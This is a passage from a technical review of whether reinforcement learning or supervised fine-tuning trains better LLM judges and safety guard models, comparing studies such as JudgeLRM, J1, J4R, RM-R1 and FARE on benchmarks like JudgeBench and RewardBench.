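The lead also depends on the reward. When Chen's team removed the parts of the reward for absolute scores and confidence, the 7B judge's agreement on PandaLM fell to 75.8 and its F1 to 70.4. Its agreement was then 2.2 points higher than SFT's, a difference that could be chance on a test of this size. SFT was also trained on GPT-4's scores, so the full reward gave GRPO no extra information. But a developer who rewarded only the ranking might see little benefit over SFT.

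Chen and colleagues argue that RL helps most where judging takes reasoning. They prompted a language model to rate, from 1 to 10, how much reasoning it takes to judge each PandaLM item, and counted items rated 5 or more as needing reasoning. They then used the 7B judges to compare five categories of request.

| Category | Items needing reasoning | F1 gain from SFT over the untrained model | Further gain from GRPO over SFT |
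|---|---|---|---|
| Office software | 6.7% | +15.2 | 0.0 |
| Social and professional networking | 11.5% | +8.4 | +1.7 |
| Search and information | 18.5% | +14.1 | +2.3 |
| Everyday tools | 24.2% | +3.6 | +4.3 |
| Entertainment and media | 28.7% | +5.6 | +4.5 |

GRPO's lead over SFT rises by about two points for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of reasoning items. A straight line accounts for 95 per cent of the variation, but it is fitted to only five categories. These cover about 700 of the 1,000 items, and all five gains are below the overall gain of 7.1 points, so the gains may be largest on the remaining items. On 35 items from the mathematics tool Wolfram Alpha, for example, F1 was 46.3 with SFT and 58.3 with GRPO.

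The ratings are also doubtful. In one of the paper's own examples, the task is to solve $x^3 - 4x^2 + 6x - 24 = 0$, and the two responses are $x = 2$ and $x = 0$. The rating was 3, meaning no reasoning was needed, and the accompanying explanation described $x = 2$ as correct. Both responses are wrong (substituting 2 gives −20, not 0), and the human annotators had marked the pair as a tie.

The two judges also differ in the order of their output. In the sample output that Chen's team printed, the SFT judge gives its scores before explaining them, so the explanation could not have helped it decide. The GRPO judge reasons before it scores. One would expect this difference alone to produce a gap that grows with the need for reasoning.

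*RoboJudge* (2026) found a smaller and less consistent benefit from RL in video judges. It trained Qwen3.5-9B to judge AI-generated videos for robotics, then tested it on two outside benchmarks with different evaluation prompts. On VideoPhy2, SFT raised the correlation with the reference scores from 0.179 to 0.299 for physical plausibility and from 0.412 to 0.552 for faithfulness to the prompt. Adding RL after SFT raised them to 0.346 and 0.572. On Physion-Eval, SFT raised Youden's J (0 for guessing, 1 for a perfect judge) from 0.056 to 0.105, and RL then lowered it to 0.093. Most of the improvement on unfamiliar videos came from SFT, and these results show the effect of adding RL to SFT rather than replacing SFT with RL.

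### From one image to two

The largest gap appeared when the task format changed. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, a team at Meta trained two judges from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct, an Alibaba model for images and text. Both judges learned from about 33,500 labelled examples in six datasets, which covered image safety, image quality and whether an image matched its caption. Every training question concerned a single image and had a two-way answer, such as "yes" or "no". The team trained one judge by SFT and the other, MT-RL-Judge, by GRPO, with 20 sampled outputs per question and a reward that combined the right answer with the right format.

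In the unfamiliar test, judges chose between two images from MJ-Bench using criteria familiar from training (safety and match to the text). Scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two possible answers.

| Test | Untrained | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnsafeBench, one image, safety | 72.78 | 89.49 | 85.22 |
| SeeTRUE, one image, match to text | 80.01 | 82.32 | 83.67 |
| ImageReward, one image, match to text | 55.07 | 63.34 | 64.97 |
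| MJ-Bench, two images, safety | 73.07 | 49.40 | 82.23 |
| MJ-Bench, two images, match to text | 59.41 | 55.82 | 60.59 |

On familiar formats, SFT and GRPO perform about equally well overall, averaging 79.9 and 79.7 across the six datasets, including three on image quality that the table omits. SFT does clearly better on UnsafeBench, and the Meta team attributes this to memorised patterns that the training and test images share. That may be right, but SFT was also better than GRPO at learning the task it was given.

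On pairs of images, the SFT judge's safety score is about what guessing would give, and 32.8 points below the GRPO judge's. SFT lowered the untrained model's score by 23.7 points, while GRPO raised it by 9.2. For match to text, SFT lowered the score by 3.6 points and GRPO raised it by 1.2. The main finding is therefore that SFT damaged an ability the model already had. The evidence that RL improved that ability is strong only for safety.

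The SFT judge learned from labels alone, since its prompts required a one-word reply with no explanation, whereas the GRPO judge's prompts required reasoning before the label. The two judges therefore differed in more than the training method, and the written reasoning by itself might have protected the GRPO judge's performance. The SFT judge, trained only to reply "Safe" or "Unsafe", may also have kept giving those replies when asked to choose between two images. The macro-F1 scores do not distinguish such replies from wrong choices.

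The fixed wording of the training prompts may also have contributed. The Meta team used one template per dataset. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) traced much of SFT's apparent failure on new instructions to such templates. When they varied the prompts during training, their SFT models followed unseen versions of the instructions well, with no loss on familiar ones. They worked with puzzles and arithmetic, so their result may not carry over to judges. Still, varying the templates or adding a few questions about pairs of images is an easy remedy worth considering before turning to RL.

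### New subjects

Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 on mathematics and ordinary chat, then tested it on other subjects too. Each training pair includes a response designed to be worse (for chat, an answer to a distorted request), so a program can check the judge's verdict on chat as well as mathematics. For chat, however, the label is an assumption, because an answer to a slightly distorted request may still serve the user well. Answers that miss the point may also be easier to spot than the flaws in two real attempts at the original request.

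The same labels can train a pointwise judge. J1's pointwise version scores each response from 0 to 10 and receives a reward if it scores the better response in the pair higher, so training doesn't require reference scores for individual responses.

Whitehouse's team did not train an SFT judge on these 22,000 pairs. The closest comparison is EvalPlanner, which uses the same base models and pairs as J1 but was trained with DPO. The part of PPE with checkable answers allows a comparison by subject. The comparison here uses the 8-billion-parameter models, with the responses presented in only one order.

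| Subject of the judged answers | Untrained | EvalPlanner (DPO) | J1 (GRPO) | J1's lead over EvalPlanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 62.9 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 11.0 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 56.3 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 8.6 |
| Code (MBPP-Plus) | 50.1 | 47.7 | 53.1 | 5.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 52.8 | 50.0 | 54.0 | 4.0 |
| Science (GPQA) | 51.4 | 50.3 | 53.2 | 2.9 |

J1 leads on every subject, but its lead is largest on mathematics, the only subject here that its training data covered directly. At 70 billion parameters, the lead is again largest on mathematics, at 4.3 points, compared with 0.6 to 3.8 points on the other subjects. If online RL mainly helped with unfamiliar subjects, the lead would probably be larger on those subjects than on mathematics. On code, science and instructions, J1 scores within four points of the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

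JudgeBench is a harder test, with 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, scored by consistent accuracy. The small J1 scored 42.0 per cent, against 30.2 for EvalPlanner and 32.3 for the untrained model. The large J1 scored 60.0, against 56.6 and 48.6, but with so few pairs its lead over EvalPlanner could be chance. Whitehouse and colleagues also tested versions of Llama that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 reasoning traces from its R1 model, which scored 30.5 and 46.0. These SFT models share J1's base, but DeepSeek trained them to solve problems rather than judge answers, so their scores are weak evidence about SFT as a way to train judges.

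Part of J1's gain on JudgeBench came from how its training handled the order of the responses. The small judge scored 36.6 when trained on each pair in one random order, 42.0 when trained on both orders, and 45.4 when it also had to be right in both orders to earn the reward. Judging each response separately helped even more. Switching the untrained Llama model from pairwise to pointwise judging gained 14 points and brought it to 46.3, above every pairwise version of the small J1. GRPO then raised the pointwise score to 57.7.

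### Training a judge not to depend on order

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) focused their training method in *J4R* on order bias. They compared 11 judges and found that the judges changed their preferred response more often on harder tasks when the order of the responses changed. They concluded that judges were often close to guessing on difficult reasoning tasks. Training on both orders as separate items helps only partly, because the judge isn't trained to treat the two items as the same question.

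Their method, Equivalent Initial State GRPO (EIS-GRPO), splits the sampled judgements for each pair between the two orders. Each judgement is then compared with all the judgements of that pair and with those in the same order. For judgement $i$ in order $\ell$, the advantage is

$$A_{i,\ell} = \frac{r_{i,\ell} - \operatorname{mean}(r_{\text{all}})}{\operatorname{std}(r_{\text{all}})} + \frac{r_{i,\ell} - \operatorname{mean}(r_{\ell})}{\operatorname{std}(r_{\ell})}.$$

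In the train question, a judge that favours whichever response comes first might make four right judgements out of four when the correct response is first, but only one out of four when it is second. Ordinary GRPO would treat the two orders as separate groups. The judge would get no training signal from the first order, because all its judgements were right. In the second, the right judgement would get +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. EIS-GRPO also compares all eight judgements, which have a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.484, so it adds 0.77 to each right judgement and subtracts 1.29 from each wrong one. In the second order, the right judgement now gets +2.51 and each wrong one −1.87, so the judge is penalised much more heavily for mistakes it avoids when the order is reversed.

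Both parts of the formula are necessary. With only the comparison across all judgements, accuracy on JudgeBench stayed at the starting model's level. This comparison covers both orders, so it understates the value of a correct judgement in the difficult order, where correct judgements are rare.

Xu's team built 10,000 training pairs, each with a right and a wrong answer, from the mathematics set MATH and ReClor, a set of logical reading questions. The judge wrote 32 judgements per pair, 16 with the answers in each order. It earned 1 for the right verdict and gained or lost 0.5 for its format. The main starting model was CompassJudger-7B, which other developers had already trained as a judge by SFT.

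### A closer match between SFT and GRPO

Xu and colleagues also trained SFT and DPO judges from CompassJudger-7B on the same pairs. Unlike the SFT judges in the two earlier comparisons, these judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The team tested them on JudgeBench and on its own ReasoningJudgeBench, which contains 1,483 pairs of right and wrong answers to questions from existing reasoning tests. GPT-4o wrote the answers in nearly all the pairs. The team chose pairs of similar length so that length wouldn't reveal the right answer.

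| Training after CompassJudger-7B | JudgeBench, consistent accuracy | ReasoningJudgeBench, consistent accuracy | ReasoningJudgeBench, same choice in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 37.7 | 68.6 |
| SFT | 42.9 | 33.0 | 57.1 |
| DPO | 46.6 | 38.8 | 69.7 |
| GRPO, one order per pair | 52.0 | 41.3 | 75.5 |
| GRPO, both orders, twice the training time | 51.7 | 42.0 | 78.0 |
| EIS-GRPO | 56.9 | 45.0 | 80.5 |

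Ordinary GRPO beats SFT by 9.1 points on JudgeBench and 8.4 on ReasoningJudgeBench. EIS-GRPO adds another 4.9 and 3.7, but that gain comes from how it handles order, and no SFT judge had an equivalent. The fairest estimate of the difference between RL and SFT is therefore the eight or nine points from ordinary GRPO. As with the image judge, much of that gap arises because SFT made the judge worse. The starting model got 172 JudgeBench pairs right. The SFT judge got 22 fewer right and the GRPO judge 10 more, a gain too small to rule out chance.

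This is the best evidence from the three studies that RL has an advantage when both judges reason, but the SFT judge had several handicaps. Its teacher, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, scored 38.8 per cent on ReasoningJudgeBench when prompted as a judge, barely more than the 7B model it was teaching. Xu and colleagues name the weak teacher and the unfamiliar style of its text as likely causes of the decline. The SFT judge also saw only one correct judgement per pair, while the GRPO judge wrote 32. When the teacher's 20 judgements of a pair were all right or all wrong, the SFT target was the verdict without reasoning. The team also used common settings for SFT and a single pass through the data.

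An SFT judge trained on CompassJudger's own correct judgements would have avoided the weak teacher and the unfamiliar style. It might have closed part of the gap, given what Hou's team found on mathematics.

ReasoningJudgeBench also contains material similar to the training data. 289 of its pairs come from ReClor, though from a different part of that dataset than the training questions, and another 260 cover mathematics. Splitting the results by subject shows where EIS-GRPO's gains occurred for both starting models that Xu's team used.

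| Part of ReasoningJudgeBench | Pairs | CompassJudger-7B, before and after | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 260 | 50.4 → 61.2 | 33.9 → 59.6 |
| Multi-step reasoning, about half from ReClor | 598 | 35.0 → 43.8 | 29.6 → 42.0 |
| Specialist subjects | 300 | 38.0 → 42.3 | 28.7 → 36.3 |
| Everyday reasoning | 325 | 32.6 → 36.9 | 29.9 → 31.4 |

These scores come from the paper's appendix, where they match the reported averages; some scores in the main table do not. The judge that started from CompassJudger gained about 10 points on the two parts closest to its training data and about 4 on the other two. The one that started from Qwen gained 26 points on mathematics but only 1.5 points, or five pairs, on everyday reasoning. J1 showed the same pattern. RL-trained judges improve on subjects outside their training data, but by much less than on subjects inside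 it, and neither study shows whether SFT judges would drop off faster.

RL can also make a judge worse at tasks it used to do well. After EIS-GRPO, the CompassJudger model fell from 83.3 to 77.8 on HHH, a test of judging helpfulness and safety, and from 70.0 to 67.7 on long answers to questions. It improved on summaries, from 64.2 to 66.9. The Qwen model, which started as a weaker judge, improved on all three. CompassJudger's declines seem at odds with the finding by Shenfeld's team that RL leaves old abilities almost intact, but without SFT scores on these tests, we can't tell whether SFT would have caused larger declines.

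### Comparisons with other judges

J4R's best judge averaged 50.4 over PPE, JudgeBench and ReasoningJudgeBench, the highest score among judges of up to 14 billion parameters in the paper's comparison. The next best, at 46.1, was an RM-R1 judge trained by distillation and then GRPO, with a different starting model and different data. Such rankings help a developer choose a judge, but they can't isolate the effect of RL.

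Two judges in the comparison, JudgeLRM-7B and the Qwen version of J4R, do share a starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both were trained with a form of GRPO, but on different data. J4R averaged 46.0, while JudgeLRM averaged 25.7, about ten points below the untrained model's 35.9. Xu and colleagues note that JudgeLRM had systematic problems with its output format, which consistent accuracy penalises heavily, so its score may understate its judgement. Still, JudgeLRM beat its SFT counterpart on PandaLM but scored below the untrained model on these harder questions. Differences in data, reward and output format can evidently matter more than whether a judge was trained by RL.

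### What each study held fixed

Only the J4R experiment compared SFT with GRPO while keeping the starting model, the training inputs and the use of written reasoning nearly the same. No study trained its SFT judge on as many judgements per input as its GRPO judge sampled.

| Comparison | Starting model | Training inputs | Reasons before the verdict | Judgements per input | RL judge's lead on unfamiliar tests |
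|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLRM, 7B: SFT and GRPO | Same | Same | GRPO judge only | 1 and 8 | 4.7 in agreement, 7.1 in F1 |
| MT-RL-Judge: SFT and GRPO | Same | Same | GRPO judge only | 1 and 20 | 32.8 on safety, 4.8 on match to text |
| J1, 8B: EvalPlanner (DPO) and GRPO | Same | Same | Both | Fixed pairs and 5 | 11.8 on JudgeBench |
| J1, 8B: R1-distilled Llama (SFT) and GRPO | Same | Different | Both | Not comparable | 11.5 on JudgeBench |
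| J4R: SFT and ordinary GRPO | Same | Same | Both, with some label-only SFT targets | 1 and 32 | 9.1 on JudgeBench, 8.4 on ReasoningJudgeBench |

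## Does the gain come from reinforcement learning or from written reasoning?

The GRPO judges in JudgeLRM and MT-RL-Judge wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, while the SFT judges they beat did not. The gain might therefore come from the reasoning, in which case a developer could get the same gain by SFT on written reasoning.

The mismatch is common because most judge datasets contain labels without explanations. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), which trained a safety judge from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gives this as a reason for using GRPO, which doesn't need examples of written reasoning. A team that applies supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the same labels will therefore usually compare a judge that reasons with one that doesn't.

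| | Verdict without prior reasoning | Reasoning, then verdict |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | The SFT judges in MT-RL-Judge and JudgeLRM | The SFT judge in J4R |
| Online RL | None of the judges described so far | J1, RSafe, and the GRPO judges in JudgeLRM, MT-RL-Judge and J4R |

In this grid, judges in the same row differ in whether they reason, and judges in the same column differ in training method. JudgeLRM and MT-RL-Judge compared the top left with the bottom right. Those judges differ in both respects, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of written reasoning.

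### Guard models that learn to reason through SFT

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, compared guard models along the top row. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on WildGuardMix, a dataset of prompts and responses with harm labels. One guard learned to output only the labels, while the other learned from reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that was given the correct labels and asked to explain them. The researchers filtered out rambling explanations and those in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned having seen the answer.

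The tests included two sets of custom safety rules. DynaGuardrail has rules such as a ban on tax advice. CoSA's rules are for particular settings and can contradict the harm categories in the training data, for example by allowing slurs in a game. The scores below are F1, in per cent.

| Guard model | Nine safety tests | DynaGuardrail | CoSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 77.4 | 74.6 | 82.2 |
| SFT on labels only | 83.2 | 87.1 | 81.8 |
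| SFT on full reasoning | 84.1 | 87.6 | 88.2 |
| SFT on one sentence of reasoning | 84.1 | 87.6 | 83.7 |
| SFT on both kinds, answering without reasoning | 84.7 | 87.7 | 83.2 |
| SFT on both kinds, answering with reasoning | 84.6 | 87.0 | 86.5 |

On the nine ordinary safety tests, reasoning added only 0.9 points, mostly from two of them. The score rose from 72.4 to 79.3 on OpenAI's moderation set and from 87.9 to 93.8 on XSTest, which focuses on harmless requests that sound dangerous. On test prompts from WildGuardMix itself, the two guards scored about the same.

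The gain on CoSA is 6.4 points, well above the variation of about two points between repeated runs. Label-only SFT raised the DynaGuardrail score by 12.5 points but left the CoSA score unchanged. So a guard can learn from labels alone to apply new rules that resemble its training categories, but it seems to need reasoning to disregard those categories.

The last two rows of the table come from a single guard. It was trained on half the examples with reasoning and half without, and a marker in the prompt showed which to use. On the ordinary safety tests it did as well without reasoning as with it, and 1.5 points better than the label-only guard, so learning from explanations apparently helped even when the guard didn't write any. On CoSA, however, it scored 3.3 points higher when it reasoned. An operator with fixed safety rules could therefore switch the reasoning off to save time. Full reasoning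 added 171 per cent to the time per item, and a single sentence of reasoning added 35 per cent.

For other judging tasks, longer reasoning may be worth the time. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, judges distilled from longer reasoning agreed more with the stronger judge they had learned from. But the judge with the shortest reasoning was also trained on fewer examples (125,000) than the one with medium-length reasoning (165,000).

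Sreedhar and colleagues repeated the main comparison with Gemma-3-4B, a smaller Google model. They report that the same trends held, particularly on custom rules, but their figures only partly support this. Reasoning raised the average score by 2.3 points on the safety tests but by only 0.3 on custom rules. The CoSA score rose by 1.9 points, while the DynaGuardrail score fell by 1.4. Changing the training data could matter as much as adding reasoning. A Llama guard model that already used reasoning improved from 86.2 to 90.9 on CoSA when the team added dialogues labelled as on or off topic to its training data.

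The team also argues that guards that reason need less training data. A guard trained with reasoning on 5,000 random examples scored 84.2 on the safety tests, as good as one trained on the full dataset. With 500 examples and the usual five passes through the data, the average was 74.6, lower than the untrained model's. Increasing the training to fifty passes raised it to 82.8, so training length mattered, as it did in Ren's experiments on mathematics. But the team doesn't report results for guards trained only on labels with the smaller sets, so those guards might have needed just as little data.

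### Reasoning without any judge training

Reasoning can improve a judge that has had no judge training. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models from Alibaba, which can either reason first or answer directly with the same weights. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model on RewardBench, with each pair of responses shown in both orders.

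| Category | Direct answer | With reasoning | Direct answer, with a detailed rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1 | 96.1 | 93.2 |
| Hard chat | 60.1 | 78.8 | 68.9 |
| Safety | 84.2 | 87.7 | 95.3 |
| Reasoning | 77.1 | 96.1 | 78.5 |

Reasoning added 10.5 points on average and used 1.8 times the computation. Showing the model seven solved examples instead added 4.5 points and used about eight times the computation. With reasoning, the judge also chose the same response whichever order the responses appeared in 91 per cent of the time, up from 83 per cent.

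The exception was safety, where the two larger models did better with a rubric that spelled out what counts as a proper refusal than with reasoning. This is consistent with judging safety being a matter of applying written rules, though the smallest model scored below 50 per cent on safety with either method.

The ten-point gain is larger than JudgeLRM's lead over the SFT judge it was compared with, although the tests are different. A judge that reasons can therefore beat one that doesn't by a wide margin, even if neither has been trained to judge. The gain doesn't show that RL is unnecessary, because Alibaba had already trained these models to reason.

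### RM-R1: distillation followed by RL

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from JudgeLRM's, trained judges in two stages and tested several of the intermediate steps. Their judges follow a procedure called chain of rubrics, which starts by classifying the request as a reasoning task or a chat task. For a reasoning task, such as the train question, the judge works out its own answer and compares the two responses with it. For a chat task, it writes a list of weighted criteria, justifies them and assesses the responses against them.

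The training data contained about 72,000 pairs, and the team collected reasoning from Claude 3.7 Sonnet for roughly 9,000 of them. About a quarter of Claude's judgements were wrong, so the team gave those to OpenAI's o3 with the correct verdicts and had it correct them. The team then trained the judge on this reasoning by SFT, and on the remaining pairs with GRPO, using seven samples per pair and a reward of 1 or −1 for the verdict.

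The results below are for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. RM-Bench tests whether a judge detects subtle errors despite differences in style, and RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 everyday scenarios.

| Training | Reasons before the verdict | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only SFT, 9,000 pairs | No | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 |
| Distillation, the same 9,000 pairs | Yes | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 |
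| Label-only SFT, all pairs | No | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 |
| Distillation, then label-only SFT | No | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 |
| GRPO alone, ordinary prompt | Yes | 89.5 | – | – |
| GRPO alone, chain-of-rubrics prompt | Yes | 90.8 | – | – |
| Distillation, then GRPO (RM-R1) | Yes | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |

The first two rows show that, with the same 9,000 pairs and no RL, reasoning raises the average score by 2.3 points, with about three-quarters of the gain coming from RMB. Adding GRPO to the distilled judge raises the average by another 2.1 points, spread more evenly over the three tests. Reasoning and RL therefore contribute about equally to RM-R1's lead. But the GRPO stage also used about 64,000 more labelled pairs, and the team did not distil reasoning for those pairs to see how well SFT alone would do.

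The RM-R1 paper does test label-only SFT after distillation, the natural alternative to the GRPO stage, and RM-R1 scores 3.4 points higher on average. But label-only SFT trained the judge to answer directly again, and its RMB score fell from 72.0 to 65.4, slightly below that of a judge that had never learned to reason. The two judges therefore differ in whether they reason as well as in whether they were trained with RL, so the 3.4 points can't be credited to RL alone.

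RL alone and SFT alone can be compared only on RewardBench, where they score 90.8 and 90.9, but nearly all the methods score about the same on that test. There is no result for RL alone on RMB, where reasoning made the largest difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that RL by itself is insufficient, but GRPO with the chain-of-rubrics prompt produced 5.0 of the 5.6 points that RM-R1 gained over the untrained model on RewardBench. Distillation before RL added only 0.6 points, and the score for the reasoning category fell from 96.3 to 95.2.

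The table also bears on the claim about data efficiency, because label-only SFT gained just 0.6 points on average when the data grew eightfold. A judge can get most of the benefit from a few thousand examples whether or not it reasons.

### RL changes the reasoning itself

The effects of RL and reasoning are hard to separate completely because RL affects how a judge reasons. In a run with the 14-billion-parameter model, GRPO without distillation made the judgements steadily longer, then training became unstable and the reward dropped sharply. When GRPO followed distillation, the judgements were longer from the start and the reward rose smoothly.

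Chen and colleagues also trained judges with GRPO on the same data but with different limits on the length of a judgement, from 512 to 8,192 tokens. Accuracy improved as the limit rose. All these judges were trained with the same RL method, so the benefit of RL depends partly on how long the judge's reasoning can be.

The content of a judge's reasoning also matters. When two judges compared two lists of the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, the one trained by GRPO alone used relevance, comprehensiveness and clarity as its criteria and chose the wrong list, while RM-R1 put accuracy first and chose the right one. RM-R1's reasoning was still partly wrong, because it counted "vision loss" as an error although the disease can damage the retina. GRPO would not have corrected this mistake, because the reward depends only on the verdict.

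The paper also offers a mathematical argument for the RL stage. Suppose a judge can use either a robust feature, such as whether an answer is correct, or a trivial one, such as its length. Let $D$ be the cases where the two features disagree, $H$ the judgements with a high reward and $L$ those with a low one. Then

$$\Pr[D] = \Pr[H]\Pr[D \mid H] + \Pr[L]\Pr[D \mid L],$$

which is larger than $\Pr[D \mid H]$ whenever disagreement is more common among the low-reward judgements. Take 1,000 judgements, of which 700 are good and 300 bad. If the features disagree in 2 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones, that makes 74 disagreements, or 7.4 per cent. A judge trained by SFT on the good ones alone would see them only 2 per cent of the time, so it would have less chance to learn that the trivial feature can mislead.

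The argument depends on disagreement going with low reward, and that fails if the labels themselves favour the trivial feature. The argument also doesn't describe RM-R1's distillation very well, because the team had o3 repair the failed judgements and kept those pairs.

### When RL made a distilled guard worse

Sreedhar and colleagues also tried GRPO on guards that already reasoned. They tested a range of learning rates, penalties and sample sizes, and every guard trained with RL did worse than its distilled counterpart. The best guard trained with RL was first distilled on 5,000 examples, then trained with GRPO on difficult ones, which a distilled guard had labelled correctly in two or three of four attempts. GRPO raised its score on one test by 1 point but lowered its overall average by 1.1. A second round of SFT with extra copies of the difficult examples raised the average by about 0.5.

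RL may have had little left to improve. The distilled guard was right in all four attempts on 85 per cent of the training data, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every output is right. The guards trained with RL also tended to miss more harmful texts, even though the team tried rewards that penalised missed harms and false alarms differently. Still, this is one team's result with one dataset and a strong teacher.

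### SFT on the judge's own correct judgements

The J4R comparison in the previous section did not include an SFT judge trained on its own correct judgements. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained such judges, called FARE, on 2.5 million examples covering five tasks, including choosing between two responses and finding the faulty step in a solution. Austin Xu led both this work and J4R.

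The method is called rejection-sampling SFT. The judge writes four judgements of each input. If any reach the right verdict, the program keeps one of those at random; otherwise it drops the input. The judge then trains on the kept judgements by ordinary SFT, and the updated judge writes the judgements for the next batch of inputs. In 40 per cent of the kept judgements for the smaller judge and 60 per cent for the larger, the team deleted the reasoning and left only the verdict, so that FARE can give a verdict with or without written reasoning.

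This resembles online RL more than it may seem. Let $p$ be the probability that the judge reaches the right verdict on a question, and $g$ the average gradient of $\log \pi_\theta$ over its correct judgements. Leaving aside clipping, length and the penalty for drift, the expected updates at the moment of sampling are approximately

$$\underbrace{\sqrt{\tfrac{p}{1-p}}\;g}_{\text{GRPO}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\big(1-(1-p)^4\big)\,g}_{\text{rejection-sampling SFT}}.$$

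Both point in the same direction. As with single-word verdicts, GRPO's penalty for wrong judgements doesn't change the direction on average. The factors are 0.33 and 0.34 at $p = 0.1$, and 1.00 and 0.94 at $p = 0.5$. They differ much only on easier questions, reaching 3.00 and 1.00 at $p = 0.9$.

The main difference is how long the judge trains on old samples before generating new ones. With 128 examples per update, the smaller FARE judge can go through about 390 updates before it writes new judgements, and the larger one about 1,950. RM-R1's GRPO stage drew new samples after eight updates. If FARE starts making a systematic error between rounds of sampling, nothing in the data corrects it until the next round. But its updates are stable and need little enough compute to train on millions of examples, and the judge never has to copy another model's style.

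### How FARE compares with RL-trained judges

The shared benchmarks put FARE ahead of most RL-trained judges of similar or larger size, but the starting models explain much of this.

| Judge | Training | JudgeBench | ReasoningJudgeBench | PPE | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1, 8B | GRPO | 42.0 | – | 59.2 | 73.4 |
| RM-R1, 14B | Distillation, GRPO | 46.9 | 43.7 | 64.0 | 81.5 |
| FARE-8B before judge training at scale | – | 48.3 | 40.6 | 60.5 | 78.1 |
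| FARE-8B | Rejection-sampling SFT | 55.7 | 51.1 | 63.8 | 79.2 |
| J1, 70B | GRPO | 60.0 | – | 72.8 | 82.7 |
| RM-R1, 32B | Distillation, GRPO | 54.3 | 46.4 | 65.9 | 83.9 |
| FARE-20B before judge training | – | 59.4 | 50.5 | 71.7 | 89.9 |
| FARE-20B | Rejection-sampling SFT | 64.3 | 57.1 | 74.4 | 90.5 |

The RM-Bench scores for RM-R1 come from the RM-R1 paper. The FARE paper lists 79.6 and 81.5, which match RM-R1's averages over three benchmarks and were probably copied by mistake. FARE-8B trails the 14-billion-parameter RM-R1 on RM-Bench with either figure, and by 2.3 points with the higher one.

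FARE-20B started from gpt-oss-20B, an OpenAI model that scored 59.4 on JudgeBench before any judge training, about the same as the finished 70-billion-parameter J1. OpenAI had already used RL to teach gpt-oss to reason, so FARE-20B's training history includes RL. FARE-8B is a cleaner example of a judge trained without RL because it started from Qwen3-8B-Base, with one round of SFT on judgements from a larger Qwen model.

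On JudgeBench, FARE-8B gained 7.4 points and FARE-20B gained 4.9. The two J1 judges, which Whitehouse and colleagues trained on only 22,000 pairs, gained 9.7 and 11.4 points from much lower starting scores. FARE shows that SFT can produce a judge as strong as the RL-trained ones, but not that SFT improves a judge as much as RL does with the same data. Part of FARE's gain on ReasoningJudgeBench may also come from material similar to its training data, because both draw on ReClor.

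Results on When2Call count against the idea that RL by itself makes a judge versatile. In this test, the right response may be to use a tool, answer directly, ask a question or decline. The two RM-R1 judges had a consistent accuracy of 19.9 and 23.9 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. CompassJudger-7B, trained by SFT, scored 41.7, and a 7-billion-parameter judge from Yu's team, trained by SFT and DPO, scored 47.2. RM-R1 tends to solve the problem first, which may be a handicap when the right response is to ask for more information. FARE-8B scored 80.3, but its training data included pairs from the same source as the test.

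### How much of RL's advantage survives

Three comparisons match reasoning closely enough to estimate what RL adds.

| Comparison | Difference with RL | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| J4R: ordinary GRPO against SFT | +9.1 on JudgeBench, +8.4 on ReasoningJudgeBench | The SFT judge had a weak teacher |
| RM-R1: distillation and GRPO against distillation alone | +2.1 on average over three tests | The RL stage used 64,000 further pairs |
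| Sreedhar and colleagues: distillation and GRPO against distillation alone | −1.1 on average over the safety tests | The RL stage used only difficult examples |

The measured gain from RL over SFT depends on how good the SFT judge is. When the teacher was strong, RL added about two points or did slight harm. RL led by eight or nine points when the teacher was hardly better at judging than its student, but in that case SFT had lowered the starting model's score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, RL after distillation mainly repaired the judge's output format. These results suggest that RL adds little to a good distilled judge on tests like these, and is most useful to a developer who has labels but no examples of good reasoning to train on.

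That advantage is much smaller than MT-RL-Judge's 33-point lead on pairs of images. But none of the matched comparisons changed the task format as much, so they don't rule out a larger benefit from RL after a change that large.

### RL without reasoning

Almost no studies train a judge by RL without written reasoning (the bottom left of the grid). *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) is an exception. It trained a judge of images and text with GRPO, once with reasoning and once with a reward for the final answer alone. The paper concludes that final answers alone did not teach the judge to reason, and that GRPO worked because of the reasoning. Since both judges were trained by RL, the comparison shows what reasoning adds to RL. Measuring the effect of RL without reasoning would require a comparison with label-only SFT.

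Even studies that carefully separate the two factors tend to leave out reinforcement learning without written reasoning. *ThinknCheck* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to check claims against a source, using SFT with and without reasoning on the same data. It also trained versions with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, but their reward included a bonus for writing the reasoning before the answer.

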